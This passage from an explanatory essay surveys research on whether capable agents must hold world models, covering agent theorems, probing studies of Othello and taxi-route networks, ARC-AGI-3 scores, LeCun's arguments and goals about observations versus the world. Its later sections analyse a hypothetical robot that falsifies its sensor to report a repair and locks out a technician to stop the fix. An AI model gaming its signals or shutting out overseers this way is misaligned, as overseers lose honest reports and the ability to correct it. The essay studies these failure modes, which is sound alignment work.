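Suppose the robot can call the lift with the button or by radio, and its only goals concern the next minute. It needs to choose whichever method is more likely to bring the lift in time. If both methods work equally well, either choice is optimal, whether they succeed 90 per cent of the time or 10 per cent. An experimenter who sees the robot choose the button therefore can't infer from this choice how often the button works.

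The proof extends this to all one-step goals by considering an environment where every action has the same effects. Any policy is optimal there, whatever the probabilities are. So an agent can be perfect at one-step goals if it knows only which action is best for each. This is also why a table with three entries was enough to regulate the greenhouse.

### An experiment with unreliable agents

The main theorem applies only if the agent's failure rate is limited at every goal, so a single goal at which the agent always fails removes the guarantee. Real agents always fail at some goals. To test how much this matters, Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes in any state. They trained agents on records of random wandering lasting 500 to 10,000 steps, with ten agents for each length. Each agent built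 a model from its record and used the model to plan. The extraction procedure used only the agents' choices.

At every training length and goal depth, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure still recovered good models. For goals of depth 50, the average error was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000. Increasing the depth from 100 to 600 reduced the error of the best-trained agents only from 0.032 to 0.031. The remaining error probably came from what the agents had learned. Spread evenly, 10,000 steps give about 100 trials for each combination of state and action, and an estimate of a probability of 0.2 from 100 trials is typically off by about 0.03.

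This is good evidence that an experimenter can recover a model from the behaviour of an agent with an uneven record of success. But these agents had a built-in model, so the result isn't evidence that agents without one develop a model.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proved a theorem that covers agents with blind spots. He assumed a limit on the average failure rate over the bets, not the worst one, and showed that the average error in the recovered model is then small too. This guarantee is weaker in that deeper goals no longer remove all the error. An agent could be hopeless at every bet about one transition in fifty and perfect at the rest. Its average failure rate would be at most 2 per cent however deep the goals were, but it could still know nothing about those transitions.

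### Randomness, simpler goals and hidden states

The original theorem assumes that the agent never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended it to agents that do, as long as their failure rate is below one half. The limit is there because a robot that chooses between lamp and horn by tossing a fair coin wins half the time without knowing anything about the lift. Even compared with a robot that always wins, its failure rate is one half.

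Below that limit, random choices still loosen the bound on the model's error. For *P* = 0.5, fifty presses and a failure rate of 0.1, Cifuentes's bound is about 0.12 for an agent that randomises, compared with 0.075 for one that doesn't.

Cifuentes also reduced the range of goals that the agent has to be good at. Written as an either-or goal, a bet that the lift will be late at most 30 times in 100 has to list every order in which this could happen. This bet and its opposite together list 2¹⁰⁰ sequences, about 10³⁰. Cifuentes used goals with only two sequences, such as "the lift is late once" or "the lift is on time *s* times in a row". If *P* = 0.3, the single late lift has probability 0.3, three punctual lifts in a row have probability 0.34, and four have probability 0.24. An optimal robot therefore bets on the punctual lifts when *s* = 3 and on the late one when *s* = 4. These two choices,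 on goals no deeper than 9, show that *P* lies between about 0.276 and 0.318.

In general, the error with these goals shrinks in proportion to (log *n*)/*n*, which is faster than the 1/√*n* rate in the original bound. For agents that aren't optimal, Cifuentes's proof again requires a failure rate below one half, though he thinks the method would probably work without that condition.

His most surprising result is that the theorem still holds for agents that can't see the state of the environment, even if every state looks the same to them. If there is no deadline, a blind robot can make its bet and then move at random until it has pressed the lobby button often enough. This works as well as navigating, and the robot never has to know where it is, or even that it has achieved its goal. But it still needs the right probability to bet correctly. The theorem doesn't show where a blind robot could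 get this probability, and presumably a designer would have to supply it.

The result requires goals about the true state of the building. If the goals were only about what the robot observes, and it always observed the same thing, its success would not depend on the lift. Cifuentes points out that an agent could then be optimal without knowing any of the probabilities. He also suggests that the result might fail if slow success counted for less than quick success, because moving at random would no longer be good enough.

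Nayebi took a different approach to hidden states and derived a requirement on memory. If two histories call for different predictions, and the goals test the difference by a wide enough margin, a competent agent must keep some record of which one occurred. For example, a robot that sees identical lift doors on every floor may have to remember which floor it is on if the lift is slower to reach the top. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) extends this result. In the earlier theorems, somebody tells the agent its task, and comparing its choices across tasks reveals its model. An agent that has only its own experience to go on must hold any information about the environment in its memory.

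### Changed conditions and causal models

All of these agents face new goals in an environment that stays the same. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, studied agents that keep the same goal while conditions change. Their agent makes a single decision, which affects how well it does but not the circumstances that matter to it. The grower's decision about heating is an example, because heating a greenhouse doesn't affect the weather.

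Conditions change when something intervenes on a variable, for example when someone pushes a barometer's needle to a new position. The agent knows what has changed but gets no chance to practise. To count as robust, it must do nearly as well as the best possible decision-maker after any intervention on any variable, or any random mixture of interventions.

Richens and Everitt proved that for almost all decision problems of this kind, an optimal agent's decisions determine a complete causal model of everything that affects its success, including which variables influence which others and with what probabilities. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, its decisions determine an approximate model, which may leave out weak influences. They also proved the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find good decisions after any of these changes.

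The proof again uses the point where a decision switches. Suppose high pressure in winter brings clear, frosty nights and also raises the barometer reading. The grower has to decide in advance whether to heat, and heating is worthwhile when the chance of frost is above 0.2. An experimenter announces that high pressure will arrive with probability λ, and that otherwise warm air will rule out frost. If the probability of frost under high pressure is 0.8, its overall probability is 0.8λ, so a good grower starts heating at λ = 0.25. The experimenter sees the switch and divides 0.2 by 0.25 to recover 0.8, the probability of frost under high pressure.

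Now suppose that, instead of high pressure arriving, someone pushes the needle up by hand. Frost keeps its ordinary probability, say 0.4, and the grower starts heating at λ = 0.5. The grower starts at the same λ if someone pushes the needle down. These decisions therefore show that the needle doesn't cause frost, even though a high needle is usually a sign of it.

The words "almost all" exclude finely balanced problems in which a variable never affects the best decision. For example, a variable might make the outcome more uncertain without changing its average, and an agent that cares only about the average could ignore the variable.

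Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a treatment. The links the doctor learned between symptoms and risk may no longer hold there. To keep making good decisions without retraining, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

Richens and colleagues point out that an agent doesn't need to know this much to pursue new goals in fixed conditions. If the needle and the pressure always rise together, an agent can pursue any goal by predicting that both will be high tomorrow. It needs to know which one drives the other only if somebody might interfere with the needle.

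Neither kind of competence requires the agent to know what would have happened if it had acted differently. Suppose the robot presses the button, the lift is late, and someone asks whether a radio call would have been quicker. In one building, lifts are late because other passengers are using them, so the lift would have been late after a radio call too. In another, the button and the radio have separate faults, and the radio call would probably have worked. Yet in both buildings, each method could have a 30 per cent chance of a late lift. Nayebi proved that even a perfect transition function doesn't in general settle such questions.

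The causal theorem assumes an agent that can cope with every possible intervention on every variable. No doctor can do this, and Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer changes to have correspondingly incomplete causal models. The theorem also excludes decisions that alter the circumstances, as most of a delivery robot's or a builder's decisions do. Richens and Everitt thought this restriction mainly simplified the proofs, and, according to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Ceriscioli and Mohan have since extended the result to sequences of decisions that affect the environment.

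### Events that happen only once

The theorem about many goals assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. This assumption fails for a delivery robot that falls down a stairwell and breaks, because it can't return to the lobby and try again. The theorem therefore doesn't cover irreversible changes such as death, breakage, burnt fuel and set concrete, which matter a great deal in real projects.

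The proof depends on this assumption because the agent has to return to the same state repeatedly. With only one attempt, the robot can bet only on whether an event will happen, such as a foundation holding. Its choice then reveals very little about the probability, at most whether it is above or below one half.

A similar argument might still work for some irreversible events. Suppose a robot can reach a desk by lift or along a narrow ledge, where it may fall and break. A competent robot takes the ledge only when the ledge gives it a better chance of arriving. An experimenter could vary the lift's reliability, note the level at which the robot switches routes, and so learn the robot's estimate of its chance of crossing the ledge safely, without a single fall. This would need a separate proof, using goals that require the robot to compare one risk with another.

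Richens and colleagues suggest that the risk of death could explain why animals have world models, because an animal that may not survive its mistakes can't rely on trial and error and has to choose well the first time. This is plausible, but their theorem doesn't directly support it. The theorem assumes that the agent can always return to earlier states, which is false in an environment where the agent can die.

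### Information that the agent may not use

A robot could make its bets about the lift by looking them up in a table where the entries from *k* = 0 to 29 are "horn" and those from 30 to 100 are "lamp". An experimenter could recover the figure of 30 per cent from the robot's choices, even though the figure appears nowhere in the table and the robot never predicts anything. By the theorem's standard, the robot's policy would contain this part of a world model.

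Richens and colleagues claim to have proved that the agent's policy encodes a world model. They don't claim to have proved that the agent plans with this model, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. They conclude that nobody can train a general agent without its learning a world model, but by "learning a world model" they mean acquiring a policy from which someone could work one out.

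How much this weakens premise 2 depends on how many goals the agent can handle. The proof uses only a small family of bets. An environment the size of the one in the experiment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, so a table with 100 bets on each would have 200,000 entries, which any computer could store. But an agent that is competent at all goals up to some depth has to handle far more. By Cifuentes's way of counting, the same environment has roughly 10¹⁸⁰ goals that offer just two sequences of three sub-goals each. Nobody could build a table that large, so the agent would need a compact way to generate its choices.

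An agent could do this by storing a model and planning with it, and it is hard to think of another method that would work across so many goals. This argument is close to Yudkowsky's argument against rulebooks. It is a good reason to expect very general agents to use models, but it depends on the limits of storage, and the theorems don't establish it.

An agent may also have an accurate model but plan badly with it, so that its choices reveal less than it has learned. Or it may plan well with an inaccurate model. The robot whose stored figure for late lifts is 25 per cent switches at *k* = 25, and the experimenter recovers that figure even if it is wrong. Richens and colleagues show that their bound then applies to the agent's own model instead of the real environment. To conclude that the model is accurate, the experimenter has to know that the robot actually succeeds at its goals.

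### Which environment the model describes

The states and actions in the theorem are those of whatever environment the goals concern. Suppose a program can achieve a wide range of goals on a Go board, such as capturing one group of stones and then connecting two others. Its environment is the board and its opponent, and a new game starts whenever one ends, so the program can reach every position again. If the opponent's habits stay fixed, the theorem implies that the program's policy encodes the rules of Go and how the opponent tends to reply. The theorem doesn't imply that the program has any information about what stones are made of or where its electricity comes from. As Nayebi remarks, no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish between situations that its goals never test.

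General competence at Go is therefore no evidence that an agent has a model of the physical world. An agent competent at a wide range of goals on building sites would need a model of those sites, including how soil, cranes and suppliers respond to its actions, at least for events it can repeat. Richens and colleagues conclude that training such an agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its surroundings. If the surroundings are too complicated or changeable for anyone to learn such a model in advance, the agent has to learn some of it on the job, and it can learn only as fast as the site responds.

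## Whether trained networks learn the world behind their data

The theorems about many goals assume an agent that already succeeds at them. Most current AI systems start as networks that learn to predict the next item in a sequence, such as the next word of a text. The network has no direct access to whatever produced the sequence. It might predict well because it has learned the structure of that hidden source, or because it has learned many shortcuts that work on its training data. Good predictions fit both explanations, so researchers look for other evidence by examining the network's internal activity, checking whether its outputs could all describe one consistent world, and testing how well it learns a new task that depends on the source's true state.

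### A board inside a network

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A list of moves therefore doesn't directly show which colour is on which square.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on 20 million games of Othello made up of random legal moves. They gave it only lists of the squares played, without the rules or a picture of the board. On new games, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. To rule out memorisation, they trained another copy without games that began at C5, one of the four possible openings. Its error rate was 0.02 per cent.

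They then trained a *probe*, a second, much smaller network that predicts the contents of each square from the first network's internal activity. The best probe was wrong about 1.7 per cent of squares. The same kind of probe was wrong about 25 per cent of squares when they attached it to an untrained network, so its accuracy evidently depended mostly on what the first network had learned, although a powerful probe might be able to work out the board from the moves by itself.

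A probe shows only that the information is present. To test whether the network used it, Li and colleagues altered the internal activity until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour. The network's predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal on the altered board, even though the list of moves had not changed. This is good evidence that the network computed its predictions from something like an internal representation of the board.

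Simple linear probes failed at first, with error rates above 20 per cent. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues found that these probes worked well when the labels were "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". A failed probe may therefore mean only that the researcher has described the state in the wrong terms.

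### Taxi routes without a consistent map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, doubted that legal moves were good evidence of a world model. They imagined a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random would make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are rarely full.

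Their main experiment used the streets of Manhattan, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way links. They trained transformers on taxi routes, each written as an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. One network was trained on shortest routes, another on shortest routes with some variation for traffic, and a third on random walks. All three produced a legal next turn nearly 100 per cent of the time. The network trained on shortest routes also found the shortest route 97 per cent of the time for pairs of origins and destinations that weren't in its training data.

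To test for a consistent map, Vafa and colleagues used the fact that two routes ending at the same corner, with the same destination, must allow the same continuations. The network trained on shortest routes scored only 0.10 out of 1 on this test, and the one trained on random wandering scored 0.50. The map they reconstructed from the random-wandering network's routes included streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. When they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan, so occasional random errors didn't explain the false streets and flyovers.

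The experimenters tested the practical consequences by forcing detours. When they replaced 1 per cent of the shortest-route network's turns with the legal turn it rated lowest, the network completed 66 per cent of its journeys. At 10 per cent, it completed 6 per cent. The random-wandering network did much better, still completing about half its journeys with three-quarters of its turns replaced.

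The same pattern appeared in Othello. The network trained on random games passed the consistency tests and handled forced moves, but one trained on championship games failed at both. Expert games and shortest routes cover few situations, so a network can predict them without learning what happens elsewhere. Random play makes this shortcut less useful, much as a variety of crops meant the grower's card had to record a probability.

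### A good map and a poor sense of position

In *World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas examined the internal activity of the random-wandering network and found a much better map than its routes had suggested. They could identify the taxi's current intersection from this activity with at least 90 per cent accuracy for 99.6 per cent of the intersections they tested.

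They also showed that the network used this information. When a taxi was one turn from its destination, they changed the network's internal representation of its position to another intersection, also one turn away but in a different direction. In 93 per cent of 200 trials, the network chose the turn that was right for the new position. It never did so without the edit, and in only 8 per cent of trials when they inserted a random intersection. Another part of the network's activity worked like a compass pointing to the destination. When they removed it, the turns stayed legal but the taxi had great difficulty reaching distant places.

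If the map was good, something else must explain the bad routes. The network represents each intersection as a pattern over 1,600 numbers, and more than 4,500 of these patterns overlap because they share a small part of the available space. When the signal for the true position is weak, noise can make the pattern for a different intersection the strongest. This error often does no harm, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar patterns, and the network can recover its position from earlier steps. But the signal becomes very weak when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 from its goal. Such situations made up 5.4 per cent of the map-drawing test, compared with 0.1 per cent of training.

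Beckmann and colleagues checked this explanation by strengthening the correct position after every move. The share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, and success in a severe detour test rose from 63 to 72 per cent. The explanation therefore seems right but incomplete, since more than a quarter of the detour rides still failed.

This defence doesn't extend to the other two networks. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7 per cent of intersections in the network trained on shortest routes, and 17.1 per cent in the one trained on varied shortest routes. Both networks had a working compass, but almost all their journeys failed in the detour test. The network that looked most skilful, because it found 97 per cent of shortest routes, had one of the worst maps.

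The training objective matters as well as the data. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), Jayden Teoh and colleagues trained networks to predict their own next internal state as well as the next turn. Beckmann and colleagues compared two networks of equal size trained on random wandering, one with this extra objective and one without. They could recover where a turn leads in 95 per cent of cases from the first network and 82 per cent from the second. This part of the map is the closest to a world model in the sense of premise 2, because it predicts the result of an action.

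Lepori and colleagues found in 2026 that language models can form a representation from a prompt but sometimes fail to use it when a task needs it. So having a representation is not enough for practical understanding, and a wrong answer doesn't prove that the model lacks one.

### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict where planets would be, but Isaac Newton's laws also applied to falling objects and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits also learns laws that apply beyond orbits, as Newton's do.

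They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, written as sequences of positions. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect, with an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 would mean no error. They then trained it further on a new quantity, the strength of the gravitational force between a planet and its sun. Newton's law is

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. A network that already represented masses and distances should need few examples to learn this.

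The network's force predictions were poor. Vafa and colleagues used a program to search for a formula that fit them, and it found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems. In one sample the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A simple method given the true masses and positions gave the correct law all five times.

The network's formula was still wrong when the researchers repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass and gave the network two correct force values for each test system. This counts against the objection that the network had no reason to learn the planets' masses in the original experiment. There, each planet was so much lighter than its sun that its own mass barely affected its orbit, and the simulation left out the pull between planets. More likely, the network learned only the shape of the path so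 far, which is all it needs to continue an orbit.

The same method produced mixed results on Othello. The researchers gave each board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, retrained networks on a few examples, and checked whether different move orders leading to the same board received the same answer. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a trained transformer scored 0.70 and an untrained one 0.71. But when the task was to identify the colour with more discs, the trained network was right 96 per cent of the time and the untrained one 75 per cent. One possible reason is that the network stores both the discs and the order of moves. Counting discs would then rely mainly on the disc information, whereas learning arbitrary labels would do little to stop the network from using move order as well.

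Vafa and colleagues also trained Othello networks to draw the whole board. The drawings often had mistakes but allowed the right set of legal moves. They took this as a sign that the networks recover just enough of the board to choose a move. The taxi network doesn't fit this interpretation neatly, because it grouped intersections by their legal turns but still distinguished between individual intersections.

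A smaller test gave three large language models of 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions of a planet at 450 times and the force at ten of them, without saying that these numbers were forces. Most of the models' guesses for the remaining times were poor. The models could presumably have stated Newton's law, which must have appeared in their training data many times, but they didn't recognise a case of it.

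### Learning a new world by acting in it

These experiments test what a network has learned from a fixed set of data. A practical agent also has to find out how unfamiliar surroundings work. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test of this ability built by the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet.

The test consists of 135 small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, and nothing changes between turns. No instructions explain the rules or the goal, so the player has to work them out by trying things, and then plan. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and they hid most of the games from AI developers.

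Scores depend on efficiency. If a typical successful person finishes a level in 10 actions and the AI takes 100, its efficiency is 0.1, and its score for the level is the square of that, or 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. An AI that tries everything will score almost nothing even if it eventually wins, so a score of 30 per cent doesn't mean that an AI solved 30 per cent of the games.

The human baseline needs similar care. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only games in which at least two of them finished every level. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games means only this. The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. OpenAI has estimated from the game logs that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

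When the test came out in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50 per cent. By late July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2 per cent, beating the previous record of 7.8 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent under the foundation's standard conditions and 99.9 per cent under different ones.

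The two September figures come from different *harnesses*, the software that passes observations to a model and returns its actions to the game. Under the standard harness, Astra kept only the notes it wrote from one turn to the next. The other harness also kept its hidden reasoning and condensed long histories to fit in the model's input. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI had already found that the official harness discarded the hidden reasoning of its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action, and dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. Fixing both raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

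Some of the low scores therefore reflected poor memory rather than an inability to work out rules. A person who had to relearn a game before every move would also play badly. But deciding what to write down is also part of practical understanding, and the standard harness tests it. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports Chollet's view that general-purpose settings are fair if every customer can use them, but that software built for the test is not. The rise from 0.50 to 62.7 per cent is the safer measure of progress because it excludes gains from the extra memory.

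How Astra played is better evidence of understanding than its score alone. Under the harness with the extra memory, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. It could hardly have done that by blind search, since the designers rejected levels that random play solved more than once in 10,000 attempts. It kept notes on objects, positions and rules in a shorthand it invented for each game. In another set-up, where it could run code, it wrote a program to predict the movements of patrolling guards and another to compare those predictions with what happened. The prediction program closely fits the definition of a world model, and it was explicit enough for anyone to read.

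There are still reasons for caution. Opus 5's developers finished it after the test's format was public, and they may have trained it on similar puzzles. The same doubt applies to Astra, which came out later. The Decoder reports that on a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, and did worse than it on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. ARC Prize points out that its games are small and predictable and have fixed goals, and doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence.

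*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report from December, gives a later score of 100 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra, which used a special set-up like the one that scored 99.9 per cent. The team Tufa Labs won the foundation's separate competition with 72.56 per cent, using a system that runs without an internet connection.

### LeCun's case for a separate world model

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that language models lack an adequate model of the world and that training on more text won't give them one. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed an agent with a separate world model that would predict the results of possible actions. The agent would search through these predictions before acting. The model wouldn't predict every pixel, because most details, such as the movement of leaves in the wind,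 are unpredictable and don't matter to the task.

LeCun argues partly by comparing the data that children and language models receive. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. He estimates that the eyes take in two million bytes per second, so the child has received about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly as much as the text used to train a very large language model. The child has learned how objects fall, stack and spill, and much of this never appears in writing.

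He also argues that a language model's answer is more likely to be wrong the longer it is, because the model produces it one word at a time. If each word has a probability *e* of making the answer wrong, an answer of *n* words is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With *e* = 0.01 and *n* = 100, that is 37 per cent.

The second argument is weaker because it assumes that every error is independent and final. A system that checks its work can correct its errors. Even the taxi network often lost its position internally and recovered within a few steps.

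Defenders of language models reply that a network can learn a world model through prediction, without a separate component for it. Zhu (2026) points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that text is full of actions and their consequences. To predict what follows "she let go of the glass", a network has to learn something about dropping things. Zhu suggests that training through interaction can then strengthen what the network has learned from text.

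The evidence now supports a version of this reply. Training on prediction alone gave one taxi network an accurate map but gave two others poor ones, so it doesn't reliably produce a good model. But Astra's record in unfamiliar games is hard to reconcile with the claim that systems developed from language models can't learn what their actions will do. Such systems are also trained by reinforcement learning, so their success doesn't show how much they learned from text. It also doesn't answer the argument about the child, because a game on a grid involves no physical objects, such as a glass that can be dropped.

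Researchers have also built systems closer to LeCun's design. Zhu distinguishes passive models, which learn what tends to happen next, from models that predict the effects of an agent's own actions. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) combined the two. It learned first from more than a million hours of internet video, then from about 62 hours of robot-arm recordings. To plan, it received a photograph of the desired result, predicted the effects of many possible movements, and chose those that it predicted would come closest to the photograph. It planned again after each movement. In laboratories that weren't in its training data, it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65 to 80 per cent of attempts, although the researchers had to supply photographs of the intermediate steps.

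Other systems practise inside their models. Danijar Hafner and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained Dreamer 4 (2025) on recordings of people playing Minecraft, a game in which players dig for materials and make tools. The agent improved by trial and error in its own simulation of the game, without playing the real one. It then mined diamonds in the real game, which can take more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, though it succeeded in fewer than 1 per cent of attempts.

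The designers built these systems to choose actions using a world model, so no probe is needed to find out whether they use one. The difficulty is keeping the model's predictions accurate far ahead. V-JEPA 2 could plan a short reach across a table, but small errors in its predictions grew over longer sequences. LeCun himself has made a similar objection to language models.

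## What an agent's goals are about

An agent with a world model can predict the results of each of its actions, but predictions alone give it no reason to prefer one action to another. It also needs a goal, and under premise 3, it can act effectively only if that goal ranks actual outcomes. Knowing what else a goal could rank helps in judging this premise.

### Three kinds of domain

Researchers often write a goal as a utility function *U*, which assigns a number to every member of the goal's domain, with higher numbers for the members the agent prefers. Two goals can have the same domain but rank its members differently, as when one chess player tries to win and another tries to lose to a child. They can also have different domains, and so rank different things.

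Suppose a maintenance robot looks after a pump, and a sensor on the pump sends it one of two readings, "repaired" or "faulty". The robot's goal could rank the states of the pump, which are physical outcomes, or the readings, which are the robot's own observations. A theorem-proving program on the same computer could have a goal about abstract objects, which would rank strings of symbols by whether they follow from certain axioms. Whether a string follows from the axioms doesn't depend on anything physical.

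The readings are physical events too, so a goal about readings concerns a very small part of the world. An agent with such a goal can still be effective, because it usually has to change something outside itself to change what it observes, but this will only sometimes be what its designers intended it to change.

### Repairing the pump or the sensor

The robot finds the pump broken and has two options. It can try to repair the pump, which works with probability 0.7, and the sensor will then report the result truthfully. Or it can leave the pump broken and alter the sensor so that it always sends "repaired". If an action's score is the probability of the result that the goal favours, the scores are:

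| Action | Goal about the reading | Goal about the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the pump | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Alter the sensor | 1 | 0 |

The robot uses the same world model for both goals. It predicts that if it alters the sensor, the reading will be "repaired" but the pump will still be broken. The goals differ only in which part of this prediction counts. A more accurate model therefore wouldn't stop a robot whose goal is about readings from altering sensors, and would only make it better at doing so.

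In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent replace its observations with any others it likes, and asked which idealised agents would use it. They argued that an agent that maximises a reward signal would set the signal to its maximum. An agent whose goal is to observe certain things would show itself those things, and an agent that tries to predict its next observation would make its observations easy to predict. Only an agent that tries to learn about its environment would avoid the box, because it would learn nothing from observations it had chosen itself.

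An agent that deludes itself may still have reasons to act on the world. Suppose the robot's goal is to receive the reading "repaired" every day for 100 days, and that each day a technician has a 1 per cent chance of noticing the altered sensor and fixing it. The robot then gets all 100 readings with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Locking the technician out would raise this probability to 1, so the robot has a reason to do so even though its goal concerns only a signal in a wire.

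### The objection that an agent only has its map

The robot has no direct access to the pump. It checks whether the pump is working by consulting its readings, its memories and a model built from them. Some people conclude that its goal can only be about the model, and that a robot able to edit the model would just mark the pump as repaired. A more careful version of the objection is that a utility function takes a description of the world as its input, and the mathematics refers to a pump only if a person interprets it that way, so an agent that maximises the function will try to change the description.

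The robot has to use its map to calculate the scores, and it uses its *present* map to predict the state of the pump after each action. This map also covers the robot's own future beliefs, so the robot can predict that if it alters the sensor and then forgets doing so, it will later believe that the pump works. If its goal is about the pump, it still gives this future a score of 0, because it now predicts that the pump will be broken.

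Engineers could instead build a robot with a goal about its future beliefs. Altering the sensor would score 0 if the robot expected to remember doing it, and 1 if it could also erase the memory. The objection is correct about this robot but doesn't show that every robot must be like it.

A robot with a goal about the pump also has a practical reason to keep its map accurate. Suppose it has time for two repair attempts, and each attempt leaves the pump running with probability 0.7, even if the pump was already running. With an accurate sensor, the robot makes a second attempt only if the first one failed, so the pump ends up running with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.91. If it has disabled the sensor, it can't tell whether the first attempt worked, and the probability is 0.7 whether or not it makes a second.

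An agent with this kind of goal can never be certain that it has succeeded. A person who wants their friends to like them, and not just to feel liked, could be wrong for years about whether their friends do. If someone else secretly alters the pump's sensor, the robot may stop work too early. It would then have a false belief about the pump, but its goal would still be about the pump.

### Writing a goal in terms of a model

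In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), Bill Hibbard proposed a way to build agents with goals of this kind. The agent first infers a model of its environment from everything it has done and observed. It then calculates utility from the modeled state of the environment, instead of directly from its observations. Hibbard used two examples to argue that such an agent would not choose to delude itself.

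The designers have to write the goal before the agent has learned its model, so they can't point to the part of the model that represents the pump. Instead, they have to describe the pump well enough for the agent to find that part later. A description such as "whatever makes the sensor's reading change" is too loose, because it also fits the wire between the pump and the robot, and a robot that settled on the wire would again have a goal about readings. Hibbard accepted that any such description relies on assumptions about the environment and would fail in some environments, but he expected the method to work for agents designed for the physical world.

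The model can also change after the agent has found the right part. Peter de Blanc discussed this in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). Suppose the robot's first model has only two states for the pump, "working" and "broken", and its goal is for the pump to be "working". The robot then learns a better model that describes the pump by its pressure, temperature and leakage rate. No state in the new model is labelled "working", so the goal no longer determines which states the robot should prefer.

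De Blanc suggested translating between the models. The agent looks for the matching between new and old states that makes the two models' predictions agree as closely as possible. The matching can be probabilistic, so a pump with a slow leak might correspond to "working" with probability 0.6 and "broken" with probability 0.4. If "working" scores 1 and "broken" scores 0, the leaking pump scores 0.6.

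This gives the robot a goal, but the owner may consider a leaking pump useless. The old goal didn't cover leaking pumps, so no method of translation can recover an answer from it. De Blanc noted that people face such crises too. Someone who devoted their life to saving souls and then stopped believing in souls would have to decide what, if anything, they had been right to care about.

Goals about abstract objects mostly avoid this problem. Whatever physicists discover about matter, the rules of Go stay the same.

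### Whether training can aim a goal at the world

Most developers now train networks instead of writing utility functions by hand. In *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, Yudkowsky claimed that nobody knows how to use rewards and sensory inputs to aim a system's goals at particular things in its environment. He thought training would more easily produce goals about the inputs and rewards themselves, or about simple functions of them.

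If the pump's sensor is accurate throughout training, a robot with a goal about the sensor's readings will receive exactly the same rewards as one with a goal about the pump. The training data then give no reason to favour either goal, just as watching a barometer needle move with the pressure doesn't show which causes the other to change.

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, answered Yudkowsky by pointing to human development. A person's genes can't contain a picture of every dog, and the brain receives only sensations and internal rewards. Yet most people who love their dogs want the actual dog to be well, not just to see a healthy-looking dog. Turner concluded that there must be a learning process that reliably produces goals about real things, and that researchers could study it. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, replied that everyone already accepted that this was possible.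 He thought the hard part was choosing a particular thing in advance, such as diamonds, and getting a mind to care about it. He took the human case as only slight evidence that this might be easier than it looked. Another participant doubted that the human process was reliable, given how popular drugs and video games are.

Turner's example refutes the idea that learning from sensations can only produce goals about sensations. But it doesn't show how an engineer could give an agent a goal about pumps, and people's goals vary widely even though their genes are very similar.

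### The Go program and its atoms

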